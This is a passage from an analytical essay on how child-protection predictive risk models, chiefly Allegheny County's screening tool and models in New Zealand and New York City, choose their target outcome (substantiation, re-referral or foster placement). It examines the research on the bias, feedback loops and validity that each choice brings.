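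The main argument against using substantiation as the target is that the process that removes false allegations also removes true ones. A harmed child gets a finding only if someone makes a report, the agency screens it in, the case goes to an investigator rather than to alternative response, and the investigator finds enough evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances of these steps are 60, 50, 80 and 50 percent. Multiplying them shows that only 12 percent of harmed children would get a finding, and the other 88 percent would enter the training data as unharmed.

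In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, Keddell (2016) argues that decisions to substantiate vary too much for findings to represent harm. She examined figures from New Zealand, where a single national agency, then called Child, Youth and Family, handled reports. In 2014, the share of reports needing further action that ended in a finding ranged from 26 percent in Canterbury to 50 percent in the Midlands region. These regional rates had changed little since 2010. Among individual offices, the share of reports substantiated ranged from 16.2 percent in Timaru to 54.1 percent in Taumarunui.

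Keddell takes this as a sign that offices apply different thresholds, but callers in different towns may also report different things. In Wairoa, people reported 11.3 percent of all children, and investigators substantiated 18 percent of the reports. In Ōtara, the figures were 4.7 percent and 45.3 percent. In both places, investigators found maltreatment for about 2 percent of all children. Wairoa's investigators may have demanded more proof, or its residents may have reported milder concerns.

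Other evidence in the same article is harder to explain in this way. When government researchers built a model to predict findings, the office that handled the case was the fourth strongest predictor, even after accounting for the family's time on benefits and its child protection history. Findings of emotional abuse also fell from 7,992 to 6,326 between the nine months to March 2014 and the same months a year later, and findings of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. The number of reports was stable, and so were findings of physical and sexual abuse. A fall of more than a fifth in the two categories that depend most on judgement suggests the agency had changed its criteria.

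Some of the variation depends on what a finding is used for. Font and Maguire-Jack (2015), cited by Keddell, found that substantiation was less likely in American agencies that could offer services without it. If an agency reserves services for substantiated cases, a caseworker has a reason to substantiate a borderline case.

Past findings can also lead to new ones. The New Zealand agency monitored pregnant women who had previously had children removed, and if it removed the new baby at birth, it recorded another finding. A model trained on such records will give earlier findings a large weight. That weight reflects both danger to the child and the agency's closer monitoring of these mothers.

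### Two children with the same injury

Suppose two four-year-olds come to nursery with the same burn on the palm. Each father says the child touched a hot iron, but in fact each father pressed the child's hand against it. An aunt saw one father do this, while the other was alone with his child. An investigator substantiates the first case and closes the second for lack of evidence.

The training data then record one child as harmed and the other as unharmed, even though their injuries are identical and they may be in equal danger next month. The second child could even be in more danger, because the finding may bring protection to the first.

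The social work researcher Brett Drake describes substantiation with a *harm/evidence model*, in which a finding requires both harm and evidence of it. *Substantiation* (2010), a set of slides from the University of Illinois School of Social Work, concludes from his model that substantiated and unsubstantiated cases may not differ much, and that agencies should offer services based on need rather than on the finding.

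A missing witness does not necessarily spoil a risk score, however. Let h be the chance that a child in a given kind of family comes to harm, and e the chance that a harmed child's case yields enough evidence. If investigators never substantiate a false allegation, then

chance of a finding = e × h

If e is the same for every family, findings are rarer than harm but the ranking is correct, because families with a higher h also have a higher chance of a finding. The ranking can be wrong when e depends on something in the records. Suppose that 10 percent of children in families living in shelters come to harm and staff see enough to support a finding in 70 percent of those cases, while the figures for families in detached houses are 12 percent and 50 percent. The chance of a finding is then 7 percent in the shelters and 6 percent in the houses. A model trained on findings would give the shelter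 families higher scores, although their children come to harm less often. More data would not correct this, and an AUC calculated from findings would be higher for the wrong order than for the right one.

Sexual abuse is an extreme case, since the child is often the only witness. A chapter in *Children as Victims, Witnesses, and Offenders* (2009), edited by Bottoms, Najdowski and Goodman, cites studies of children whose abuse was first discovered through outside evidence, such as a gonorrhoea infection. The studies repeatedly found that fewer than half of these children disclosed the abuse. Without that evidence, most of these cases would presumably not have been substantiated. The chapter concludes that samples of substantiated sexual abuse consist of children unusually willing to talk.

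### Later outcomes of substantiated and unsubstantiated reports

If substantiation separated harmed children from unharmed ones, the two groups should fare differently later. *Defining Maltreatment according to Substantiation* (Hussey, Marshall and colleagues, 2005) tested this with data on 806 children from four American study sites. It compared children who had substantiated reports between the ages of 4 and 8 with children whose reports were unsubstantiated, and found no significant difference in their average scores on 10 measures of behaviour and development.

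Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, examined whether substantiation predicted later reports. They used a national survey that followed families whom agencies had investigated between November 1999 and December 2000. Children with a substantiated report were more likely to be reported again, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the case. Poverty and developmental problems, however, were associated with higher rates of new reports. The researchers recommended that agencies stop making services depend on substantiation and keep data on every report that was not clearly mistaken or malicious.

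Putnam-Hornstein (2011), in *Report of Maltreatment as a Risk Factor for Injury Death*, studied injury deaths in early childhood among children with and without an earlier allegation of maltreatment. An earlier allegation was the strongest independent risk factor for a fatal injury before age five, according to Youth Today's *Maltreatment Allegations, Substantiated or Not, a Risk Factor* (2011). Of the 381 children killed by intentional injuries, a third had been reported earlier, compared with 17 percent of the 1,438 children whose fatal injuries were unintentional. A report can therefore be a warning sign even when no finding follows, though these counts do not show whether a finding indicates additional risk.

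These studies give good reason not to treat an unsubstantiated report as proof that a child was safe, but they are weaker evidence that a finding carries no information. A sample of 806 children could be too small to detect a modest difference. Agencies also respond to findings, so the two groups could end up alike because the substantiated children started out in more danger and then received more help. Every child in the comparisons by Hussey and by Kohl had already been reported, so neither comparison shows how substantiated children differ from children in general.

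The studies also do not show whether a model trained on findings would rank children well. Such a model relies on characteristics that many substantiated cases share, rather than on the accuracy of any single finding. These characteristics may also be common among harmed children whose cases investigators could not prove.

### Points-based forms

Most American agencies still assess risk with forms that workers fill in by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technology* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families that calls the forms slow and error-prone. In Structured Decision Making, the most widely used set, caseworkers complete a risk assessment at the end of an investigation. They assign points for factors such as earlier reports, the number of children in the home and the caregiver's drug use. The points place the family in a risk category, which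 the caseworker can override.

Developers of such forms choose the questions and points by checking which answers preceded further maltreatment in past cases, and they commonly count a new substantiated report as further maltreatment. The form can have the same problem with its target outcome as a predictive risk model, although it may look more like professional judgement. Shlonsky and Wagner (2005), whom Keddell quotes, warned that substantiation in the data behind these assessments may reflect institutional factors unrelated to the child or the parents.

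### The New Zealand model

Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the AFST team, helped design a model for New Zealand that predicted substantiated maltreatment. The most ambitious proposal was to score every baby at birth, before anyone had made a report, and offer extra support to the families with the highest scores. Government researchers later built a version that covered all births. Of the children in its top 5 percent of scores, 31.6 percent had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five. The records cannot show how many of the others had been safe.

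RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reported that officials wanted to test the model by scoring all 60,000 children born in one year and following them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study in November 2014 and later said that it would have treated children like lab rats. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers* says she objected to producing risk scores in real time but offering only the usual services. The study would have come closer than most to measuring latent risk, although the usual services would still have affected the results.

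In December 2014 the ministry decided to try the model at intake instead, to help staff deal with reports they had already received. Its use at birth did not go ahead. As of October 2017 the government had still not decided whether to use predictive models, according to VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making*.

*Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, 2018) tested a version of the model on children whose first years had already passed. The researchers used the records of children born in 2010 to build a model that predicted a substantiated finding by age two, then scored children born in 2011. They checked the scores against deaths and hospital stays, which the model had not been trained to predict.

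The table compares the highest-scoring 10 percent of children with the rest. The first and last rows come from the researchers' abstract. *Greater rates of mortality linked to infants at risk for maltreatment*, Lin's summary for doctors, gives the other figures and the confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Rate relative to other children | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death after the first four weeks of life | 4.8 times | 3.2 to 7.2 |
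| Death from inflicted injury | 9.9 times | 4.2 to 23.3 |
| Death from unintentional injury | 9 times | 3.9 to 20.7 |
| Hospital stay for maltreatment-related injury | 9.6 times | 5.8 to 15.8 |
| Hospital stay for a long-bone fracture | 2.6 times | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Hospital stay for any injury | 2 times | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Half of the children who died of injuries and half of those hospitalized for maltreatment-related injuries had scores in the top tenth, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), which published the study.

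This is the best evidence that a model can learn something about harm from findings, despite the variation that Keddell describes. The scores identified children at much higher risk of events that hospitals and death registers record. There were few injury deaths, however, so the intervals for them are wide. The test also cannot separate maltreatment from the other dangers of a hard start in life. The model's 15 predictors included premature birth and a mother's history of mental illness or drug use, and a child in such circumstances may be more likely to die in an accident even if nobody has mistreated them. The figures for inflicted and unintentional deaths were almost equal, which is consistent with a score that measures general danger to small children rather than abuse in particular. If so, a high score would be a poor reason to suspect the parents, though it would still be a good reason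 to offer the family help, as the researchers proposed.

### New York City's model

Since May 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a model trained on substantiation findings. The model runs later than the AFST, on the tenth day of an investigation. It scores every child in the case and ranks the case by its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, starting with the highest scores. If the unit finds gaps in the work, it asks the field office to fix them. Neither the unit nor the investigators see the scores.

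ACS describes the tool as predicting "severe harm", which the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) defines as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The city's *2021 Algorithmic Tools Reporting* gave the period as 18 months. The definition does not mention how serious the injury is, so a confirmed case involving a bruise could count, while a baby who nearly starved would not count unless investigators also confirmed physical or sexual abuse.

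Leaving out neglect is useful because it avoids many of the findings that depend most on judgement. In New Zealand, findings of physical and sexual abuse held steady while other findings fell. Three other ACS tools predict any "indicated" investigation, New York's term for a substantiated one, including for neglect. One of them ranks families already receiving services so that senior staff can give more attention to those with high scores. A high score from that tool may therefore point mainly to neglect, while a high score from the severe harm model may point to violence or sexual abuse.

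ACS recently retrained the severe harm model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the older data less representative. It had trained the earlier version on investigations from April 2014 to April 2016 and tested it on those from the following year, according to the previous edition of the city's report, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). The new test cases come from the same years as the training cases, so the test is a weaker check of how well the model performs when practice changes. The new data also span the change in New York's standard of proof, so the same evidence could have led to a finding in 2015 but not in 2023.

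The updated model also scores CARES cases, because so many families now go to that track, but ACS trained it on closed investigations. Families whom staff send to CARES may differ from those they investigate, and using the model for both groups assumes that the same records imply the same risk in each.

For *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), The Markup obtained ACS's internal audit of an earlier version of the tool, which used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. The audit found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm more accurately than the agency's old selection rules, such as choosing cases with a child under one. ACS also acknowledged in the audit that the training data probably contained bias, and that predictions about flagged cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct" because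 severe harm is so rare. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the tool has flagged a case.

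## Re-referral: a new report about the same child

Unlike substantiation, a re-referral requires only another call about the same child. The caller may be sincerely worried or only claiming to be, and may be describing something already reported. A re-referral therefore does not establish that anyone harmed the child.

The absence of a new report is also poor evidence that a child is safe. A ten-year-old sees a teacher on most weekdays, whereas a baby may go months without anyone outside the family looking closely. If both suffer the same neglect, someone could easily report the ten-year-old again but not the baby.

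### The appeal of re-referral as a target

Within two years, 53 percent of screened-out children and 45 percent of screened-in children were re-referred. When the developers tried refitting their models in January 2017, they had 36,585 records of screened-out children, which would include about 19,000 re-referrals at the 53 percent rate. Their 46,503 records of screened-in children would include only about 6,000 placements.

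The county also records re-referrals for children it never investigated, so a model can learn something about what happens after a screen-out.

Re-referrals usually come from people outside the agency, so they depend less on agency staff than findings or removals do. A teacher who calls the hotline has not seen the child's score and may not know about earlier reports, which are not public.

### The Version 1 model

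V1's re-referral model gave weights to 59 variables, and its placement model gave weights to 71. In test data, the re-referral model had an AUC of 0.73 with race as a predictor and 0.72 without it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county adopted the version without race. That version ranked Black children less accurately, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.73 for other children.

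The model also did worse on referrals from early 2014, whose two-year follow-up ran into 2016. In late 2014 Pennsylvania changed its definitions of maltreatment and required more people to report suspected abuse, and referrals increased. A child might therefore have been re-referred in 2015 when a child in the same circumstances in 2012 would not have been.

With race included, the AUC was 0.73 for referrals from 2013 and 0.68 for those from 2014. In the version the county adopted, it fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. That drop could be due to chance, since fewer than 900 of the test records came from 2014. The placement model showed no similar drop. The developers tentatively suggested that the new law had less effect on an event as extreme as placement.

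All of these AUCs may be too high. The developers later realized that siblings could have been split between the training and test data, which inflated the AUC they had reported for placement and presumably the one for re-referral. This may also help explain why a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.87 for re-referral in January 2017. With about 730 variables, such a model can learn details specific to one family and then appear to predict well for a sibling in the test data.

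### One score from two models

V1 gave every child on a referral two scores from 1 to 20, one from each model, but showed the screener only the highest number. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services illustrates this with a referral involving two children:

| Child | Placement score | Re-referral score |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 12 | 15 |
| Younger | 7 | 11 |

V1 would show the screener 15, the older child's re-referral score. V2 introduced a rule that uses only placement scores, and under that rule the screener would see 12.

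The 15 ranks the older child's chance of another report if staff close the case, while the 12 ranks the same child's chance of placement if they investigate. A screener who saw only the 15 could not tell whether it was for re-referral or placement. The same score could also mean very different probabilities for the two outcomes, because re-referral after a screen-out was about four times as common as placement after a screen-in.

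A high re-referral score could not make investigation the default, however. The threshold for what V1 called a "mandatory" screen-in depended only on the placement score. For all other referrals, the higher of the two scores determined whether the screener saw the label low, medium or high. The developers applied these rules to past referrals:

| V1 group | Share of referrals | Re-referral within two years | Placement within two years |
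|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 percent | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Medium | 28 percent | 42 percent | 4 percent |
| High | 27 percent | 55 percent | 9 percent |
| Mandatory | 24 percent | 47 percent | 22 percent |

Placement was about twelve times as common in the mandatory group as in the low group. Re-referral varied much less and was most common in the high group. This is partly because of the rules, which would put a family with a high re-referral score and a moderate placement score in the high group. Staff had also screened in three quarters of the mandatory group, and screened-in children have fewer re-referrals. Even so, the families who were re-referred only partly overlapped with the families whose children went into care.

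### Why the county dropped it

The county dropped re-referral in V2 partly because children in custody disputes, or in other families that draw repeated calls, can have high scores without being in unusual danger. The department wrote that high scores "could reflect" such situations, which does not show that they often did.

Evidence from California suggests that repeat reports about a child usually come from more than one person. In *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, Palmer, Font and colleagues (2023) followed 43,419 children born in 2000 whose first investigation concerned only neglect. By age 18, 64 percent had been the subject of another report, and about half of those children had a later report alleging physical or sexual abuse. The researchers knew who had made both the first report and a later one for 67 percent of re-referred children. Of these,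 94 percent had a later report from a different kind of reporter, such as a teacher when the first reporter was a doctor.

Later reports from new sources make it hard to dismiss most re-referrals as one person's grudge, but they offer limited reassurance. Re-referred children had five later reports on average, over as many as 18 years, so at least one was likely to come from a new source. A parent in a custody dispute can also take the same complaint to a doctor, a school and the police.

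The county's second reason concerned race. Black children are more overrepresented among referrals than at any later step, so a model that predicts referrals tends to give too many of them high scores. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis use this as an example of bias that enters through the choice of outcome, which removing race from the predictors does not fix. Changing the target does not necessarily fix it either. In the developers' figures, 51 percent of the mandatory group were Black, compared with 41 percent of the high group, even though placement scores alone determined who was in the mandatory group. (This does not directly compare the two targets, because the mandatory group was meant to contain the most serious cases.)

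Screeners were also less likely to think that calls with high re-referral scores needed an investigation. But they disagreed with many high placement scores too. When a high score made investigation the default, staff screened in only about 61 percent of GPS referrals. According to the department, many of these children were older, and the allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to staff. The department defended the scores because hospital data showed that the children had an elevated risk of serious injury. Screeners' doubts are therefore a weak reason to drop a target unless other evidence supports them.

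The fourth reason may be the most important because it relies on evidence from outside the agency. When the developers compared scores with children's hospital visits for injuries, the re-referral scores seemed to add nothing to the placement scores. The re-referral scores could still have been related to injuries, since the two models drew on many of the same records. The injury charts in the 2017 methodology report use only placement scores, which makes it hard to judge how the two sets of scores compared.

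The county continued to use re-referral for another purpose. The evaluators used a new report within 60 days as part of their test of whether a screen-in had been justified.

### Earlier reports and later deaths

The main evidence for taking even an unconfirmed report seriously comes from studies of children who died. In a 2011 study, Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, used records of 4.3 million California births. After accounting for differences at birth, she found that children with an earlier report died from intentional injuries at 5.9 times the rate of unreported children, and from unintentional injuries at twice the rate.

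In her dissertation on the same births, *Do "Accidents" Happen?* (Hornstein, 2010), she divided the reported children by the most serious response their reports received. The table gives each group's rate of death from any injury before age five, relative to unreported children with similar characteristics at birth.

| Most serious response to a report | Relative rate of injury death | 95 percent confidence interval |
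|---|---|---|
| Closed without an investigation | 2.49 | 1.62 to 3.81 |
| Investigated, unfounded | 2.27 | 1.77 to 2.88 |
| Investigated, inconclusive | 2.05 | 1.58 to 2.68 |
| Substantiated, never in foster care | 3.40 | 2.87 to 4.03 |
| Substantiated, some time in foster care | 1.38 | 0.87 to 2.19 |

The first row is the most relevant to a hotline. These children died of injuries at about two and a half times the rate of similar children whom nobody had reported, even though California staff had decided they did not need a visit. The estimate for intentional injuries alone was almost the same, but it was based on so few deaths that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 7.75 times. The evidence that screened-out children are at higher risk therefore comes mainly from accidental deaths.

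Substantiation did indicate a higher risk of fatal violence. Children with a substantiated report who had never been in foster care died from intentional injuries at 10.4 times the rate of unreported children, compared with 2.7 times for children whose reports were unfounded.

These deaths are also very rare. Among children born between 1999 and 2002, about 81 per 100,000 reported children died of an injury before age five, compared with 47 per 100,000 unreported children. About four fifths of the children who died of injuries had no earlier report, so a better screening decision could not have saved them.

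*Association of Child Maltreatment With Risk of Death During Childhood* (Segal, Doidge and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pattern in South Australia. The study compared 1,635 children who died between one month and 16 years of age with 8,175 who were alive at the same age. After adjustment for health at birth and family circumstances, children whose reports the agency had never investigated died at 2.69 times the rate of children with no reports. The rate was 3.16 times as high after an unsubstantiated investigation and 2.93 times as high after a substantiated one without a placement.

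In Washington State, Rebbe and colleagues (2020) found that an earlier report was the strongest risk factor for a hospital stay with abusive head trauma, according to *A Systematic Review of Pediatric Abusive Head Trauma*. Children with an earlier report had about four times the risk of other children.

Other studies link reports to deaths that may have little to do with violence. Using records of nearly 3.5 million California births, Schneiderman and colleagues found that infants with a maltreatment report had a higher risk of dying from medical causes, according to *Risk for death increased for infants after maltreatment report* (Medical Xpress, 2021). In *Child Protection System Involvement and Risk of Pediatric Overdose Mortality*, Palmer, Prindle and colleagues (2026) found that young people in California with only unsubstantiated reports had over four times the risk of a fatal accidental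 drug overdose as those with no reports. A report therefore seems to indicate many kinds of danger, including illness and unsafe surroundings, and not just the kind the caller describes.

The type of allegation still matters. *Risk of Fatal Injury in Young Children Following Abuse Allegations* (Putnam-Hornstein, Cleves and colleagues, 2013) found that children reported for physical abuse died from intentional injuries at five times the rate of children reported for neglect, but were less likely to die from accidents. V1's target counted every new report equally, whether it alleged physical abuse or neglect.

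The chairman's letter that opens *Within Our Reach* (2016), the report of the federal Commission to Eliminate Child Abuse and Neglect Fatalities, draws a lesson for hotlines from research of this kind. It describes a hotline call as the best predictor of a later death from abuse or neglect, whatever the agency does about the call, and warns that screening out calls can leave children at high risk unseen.

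### Whether a second report adds to the first

These studies compare reported children with unreported ones, but the AFST scores only children who have already been named in a referral. Re-referral would be a justified target only if a second report indicated danger beyond what the first did.

*Re-envisaging child protection contacts as an early prevention opportunity*, an Australian study of children starting school, suggests that children with several reports fare worse than those with one, but only modestly. The researchers measured the share of five-year-olds who had developmental problems or a diagnosed medical condition. In New South Wales, this was 21 percent among children with no child protection contact. Among children whose most serious contact was a report, it was 34 percent after one report, 38 percent after two and 40 percent after five or more. In South Australia, the share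 rose from 24 percent with no contact to 42 percent after one report and 50 percent after five or more. In both states, the increase from no contact to one report was larger than the increase from one report to five or more. However, these figures don't measure injuries, and they leave out children whose later reports led to more serious contact.

If an earlier report is a warning sign, a model can use it as a predictor without having to predict future reports. V2 still draws on a family's child welfare history. The studies of deaths therefore support using past reports as predictors more clearly than they support using re-referral as the target.

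The better argument for re-referral as a target is that it used data on children whom staff had screened out. A narrower target, such as a new report of physical abuse from a different kind of reporter, might have reduced the problem of repeat callers while still using those data. Instead, the developers trained and tested V2 on 45,801 records of screened-in children, so no part of it was trained on what happened to children after a screen-out.

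## Foster placement: the outcome the Allegheny tool predicts

Since December 2018, placement has been the AFST's only target outcome. A score of 20 now means that at least one child on the referral resembles past children whom judges removed from home at the highest rates within two years of an investigation. Staff treat the score as a guide to danger, which makes sense only if removal is correlated strongly enough with danger.

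### The argument for placement

The developers give four reasons for predicting foster placement. They say that agencies remove a child only when they have severe concerns about the child's safety, and that a judge has to order the removal, so the agency cannot do it alone. They also say that a removal leaves a clear record and that removals happen often enough to train a model on.

In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (2025), the developers, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, call removal a proxy for abuse and neglect that usually go unobserved. They preferred it to allegations, which come from the community, and to substantiation, which the agency decides, because a removal also involves the courts. *Better Together?*, which reports a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, describes placement as "one of the more relatively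 firm indicators of severe concern" in an agency's own records, but acknowledges that workers have some discretion over it.

The claim about frequency is the easiest to check, and it is correct. About one in eight screened-in children in the county's early data entered foster care within two years. Even among all newborns in the county, 18 per 1,000 entered care before their third birthday, about ten times the rate of deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment over the same ages.

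Even if all four claims are true, the argument also requires that children in equal danger have a roughly equal chance of removal, whatever else their records contain. Otherwise a model trained to predict removal will give higher scores to families whose circumstances make removal more likely, even when their children are in no greater danger.

### What the concern is about

Nationally, neglect was a factor in 55 percent of entries to foster care in fiscal year 2025, compared with 13 percent for physical abuse. Neglect can be more dangerous than physical abuse; a baby whose parents are unconscious, for example, may be in more danger than a teenager whose father has slapped her. But neglect is also the category hardest to separate from poverty. The neglect cases that the AFST scores range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal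 system’s struggle*.

The developers built V1 from both CPS and GPS referrals, so its training data included some removals that followed allegations of serious abuse. Neglect probably accounts for a larger share of removals among the GPS calls for which staff use the score than it does in the national figures.

A critic's letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) describes how poverty could skew a model's predictions. Someone reports a family because it is poor. A year later the family is still poor, and someone mistakes its poverty for neglect and reports the family again. The letter is about reports, but poverty could also lead to removal if a family cannot find safe housing soon enough to satisfy a court.

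To see how this would affect the scores, suppose 5 percent of children are in serious danger both in families with secure housing and in families who keep losing theirs, and the agency removes half of the endangered children in each group. It also removes 1 percent of the safe children in the first group and 5 percent in the second. The overall removal rates are about 3.5 percent and 7 percent. A model trained on removals would rate the second group as about twice as risky, although its children are in no more danger. Nobody knows how often safe children are actually removed, because no record shows which removed children would have been safe at home.

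County officials accept part of this criticism. *Automating Inequality* (Eubanks, 2018), which criticizes the tool, quotes Erin Dalton, then head of the county's data office, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. She was referring to the county's data systems, which hold more information about families who use public services. This affects the predictors, whereas the housing example concerns the target. V2 dropped public benefits data from the predictors, but the removals used to train it could still have depended partly on poverty.

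### The judge's part

In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argued that foster placement is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge and lawyers for every side are involved. It was responding to the objection that the AFST merely predicts what the child welfare system will do.

A judge can reject a weak case but cannot order placement for a child whose case the agency never brings. The value of court review as an independent check also depends on how often judges disagree with caseworkers, and the department's reply gives no figures on refusals. If judges approved nearly every request, placement would reflect the agency's opinion almost as directly as substantiation does.

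The department's 2019 technical report on V2 accepts as valid the concern that a model trained on placement may predict "institutionalized or system response" rather than the true risk to children. The developers responded by comparing the scores with hospital records and critical incidents. This is a better reply than the one about judges, because hospitals keep their records independently of the agency.

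### A clear record of a variable decision

A removal has a date and a court order, so the county's own database is unlikely to miss one. But if a caseworker persuades a mother to let her son live with his aunt, and nobody goes to court, the data may show that he stayed safely at home. The county may also record no placement if a family moves away and a judge elsewhere removes the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues warn that such moves could weaken similar models in places where many families cross county borders.

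Even complete records may not show that counties apply different standards. *Better Together?* reports that staff in the Colorado county screened in about 30 percent of referrals, while Allegheny staff screened in about 41 percent of GPS referrals under V1. These rates don't measure placement, and the two counties may receive different kinds of calls. But a child whom nobody visits is less likely to go into care, so two children in the same danger could have different chances of placement in the two counties. The Colorado tool's developers trained it on referrals from the trial county and others in the state, so its predictions reflect a mixture of local practices.

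Standards also change over time. The federal Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 allowed agencies to spend foster care money on services for families whose child is at imminent risk of placement. If those services work, some children whom a judge would have removed in 2012 can now stay at home. V2 was trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014. If removals have since fallen by the same proportion for every kind of family, its ranking is still sound, but the probabilities behind the scores are too high. The ranking becomes less reliable if the new services help some families more than others, for example parents with drug problems more than homeless parents.

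### Feedback from scores to later removals

Staff use the scores to help decide which families to investigate, and an investigation can lead to a child's removal. The tool can therefore help cause the event it predicts. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit based on data and model weights supplied by the county, calls this a feedback loop. The ACLU researchers ask how anyone can measure the tool's errors when the tool influences the outcome used to check its predictions.

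Good evidence supports the first step in this loop. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2024 brief, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) compared screening decisions before and after the county introduced the AFST. They found that staff became less likely to investigate the lowest-scoring referrals and more likely to investigate the highest-scoring ones.

The county's policy is to withhold the score from investigators and the courts, but a high score can still be the reason an investigator visits.

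However, the loop could not have affected the data used for V1 or V2, because the county only started using the AFST in August 2016. The developers used referrals from 2014 and earlier, and the V2 data recorded outcomes only up to 31 July 2016. The ACLU's objection therefore applies to accuracy figures calculated from later cases and to any version trained on them, but not to the AUCs the developers reported for V1 and V2.

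If the county retrains the model on recent referrals, the tool's earlier scores could influence the new training data. Using only screened-in children, as V2 did, partly protects against this. If staff investigate more families of a certain kind, more of those families' children may enter foster care, but the share of investigated children who enter care won't necessarily rise. The protection is incomplete because many screened-in children are referred again within two years, and the tool scores those new referrals too.

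Suppose two groups of 1,000 investigated children are in equal danger. The county has many records on the first group, whose scores are high, and few on the second, whose scores are low. The first investigation leads to 80 removals in each group. Callers then report 400 children from each group again. Because of the scores, staff investigate 300 of these children in the first group and 200 in the second. A tenth of the new investigations end in removal, which brings the totals to 110 and 100. A model retrained on these outcomes would predict a higher chance of placement for the first group, 11 percent compared with 10 percent, although the old scores produced the whole difference.

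A gap of one percentage point is small, but it could widen if the next model's scores lead to still more investigations of the first group. Each investigation also adds to a family's child welfare history, which the model uses as a predictor. Training on cases that the scores did not influence could help. In the Colorado experiment, worker teams could consult the tool only for a randomly chosen set of families, so the remaining families' cases could be used for this training.

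### What removal does to children at the margin

A few extra removals would be less worrying if removal always made children safer. To test whether it does, several economists have used differences in how strongly investigators or judges favour removal. In many places a new case goes to whoever is next on the rota, so chance determines whether a family gets a strict or a lenient official. Simply comparing children in care with children at home would be misleading, because the children in care usually started out in worse circumstances.

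Suppose strict investigators remove 12 of every 100 children and lenient ones remove 8. Years later, 22 percent of the children assigned to the strict group have a criminal record, compared with 21 percent of those assigned to the lenient group. Since the rota made the groups alike at the start, the researchers attribute the difference of 1 point to the extra 4 removals:

effect of removal = (22 − 21) / (12 − 8) = 0.25

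Removal therefore raised the chance of a criminal record by 25 percentage points for children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. The calculation assumes that strict and lenient investigators differ only in how often they remove children. If strict investigators also arrange different services, the estimate combines the effect of removal with the effect of those services.

*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) applied this method in Illinois. Doyle found that children at the margin, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Those who went into care had higher rates of juvenile delinquency and teenage motherhood, and they earned less. He urged caution in interpreting the estimates because they were so large. In a 2008 study, he found that placement made children at the margin two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice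 system in adulthood.

Gross and Baron (2022), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, found the opposite in Michigan. Placement roughly halved the chance of a later allegation that someone had maltreated the child. It also raised maths scores by about a third of a standard deviation, enough for an average pupil to overtake about 13 percent of their classmates. The gains appeared after the children left care and most had returned to their parents, which suggests the parents had improved in the meantime.

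Other results are also mixed. Bald and colleagues (2022) studied children in Rhode Island whom the agency had investigated before age six, and found that removal raised girls' test scores but had no detectable effect on boys. In Sweden, Helénsdotter (2024) used differences between judges to estimate the effect of removal, and found that it increased the risk of death among children whom some judges would remove and others would not.

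These findings are compatible if the effect of placement depends on the child's age, the length of the stay and what happens to the parents during it. Many of the Illinois children entered care in the 1990s, when stays there tended to be long, whereas most of the Michigan children went home. None of the studies estimates the effect on children whom nearly every official would remove. Those children may gain far more from placement, and may also have the highest scores.

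The method works only because officials disagree about comparable families, so whether a child goes into care depends partly on which official is assigned by rota. This makes placement a noisier proxy. It is a less serious problem for a model than poverty, because the rota is unrelated to a family's records and so doesn't push up the scores of any particular group.

### High risk and the benefit of acting

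A high chance of removal does not show that removal would help, because predicting an event is different from estimating its effect. Suppose a 16-year-old boy has a 40 percent chance of serious harm at home and a 35 percent chance in care, perhaps because he keeps running away from wherever he lives. A baby has a 15 percent chance at home and a 3 percent chance in care. The boy is in more danger, but removal would reduce his risk by only 5 percentage points and the baby's by 12. Similarly, an investigation may do the most good for a family with a moderate score and a problem that a caseworker can fix.

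*Better Together?* offers some evidence that workers take this into account. The researchers found that access to the tool improved children's outcomes without increasing investigations of high-scoring children. They suggest that workers used the score to judge the level of risk and also considered how much a particular child would benefit from an investigation. This is the researchers' interpretation, since the experiment did not measure what workers thought each investigation would achieve.

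### How the county describes the score

The county's current web page describes the score as the likelihood of harm within two years, but the county's other descriptions refer to removal from the home. An older county web page said that "the higher the score, the greater the chance of future out-of-home placement", and the department's analytics website describes the tool as predicting a later foster care placement. The technical report on V2 refers to safety issues significant enough to lead to a court-ordered placement, and the 2024 brief defines the score in much the same way.

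The newer wording is easier to understand and describes what the county cares about, but it changes which predictions count as correct. If a child is badly hurt but never removed from home, a low score is correct under the technical definition but wrong under the public one.

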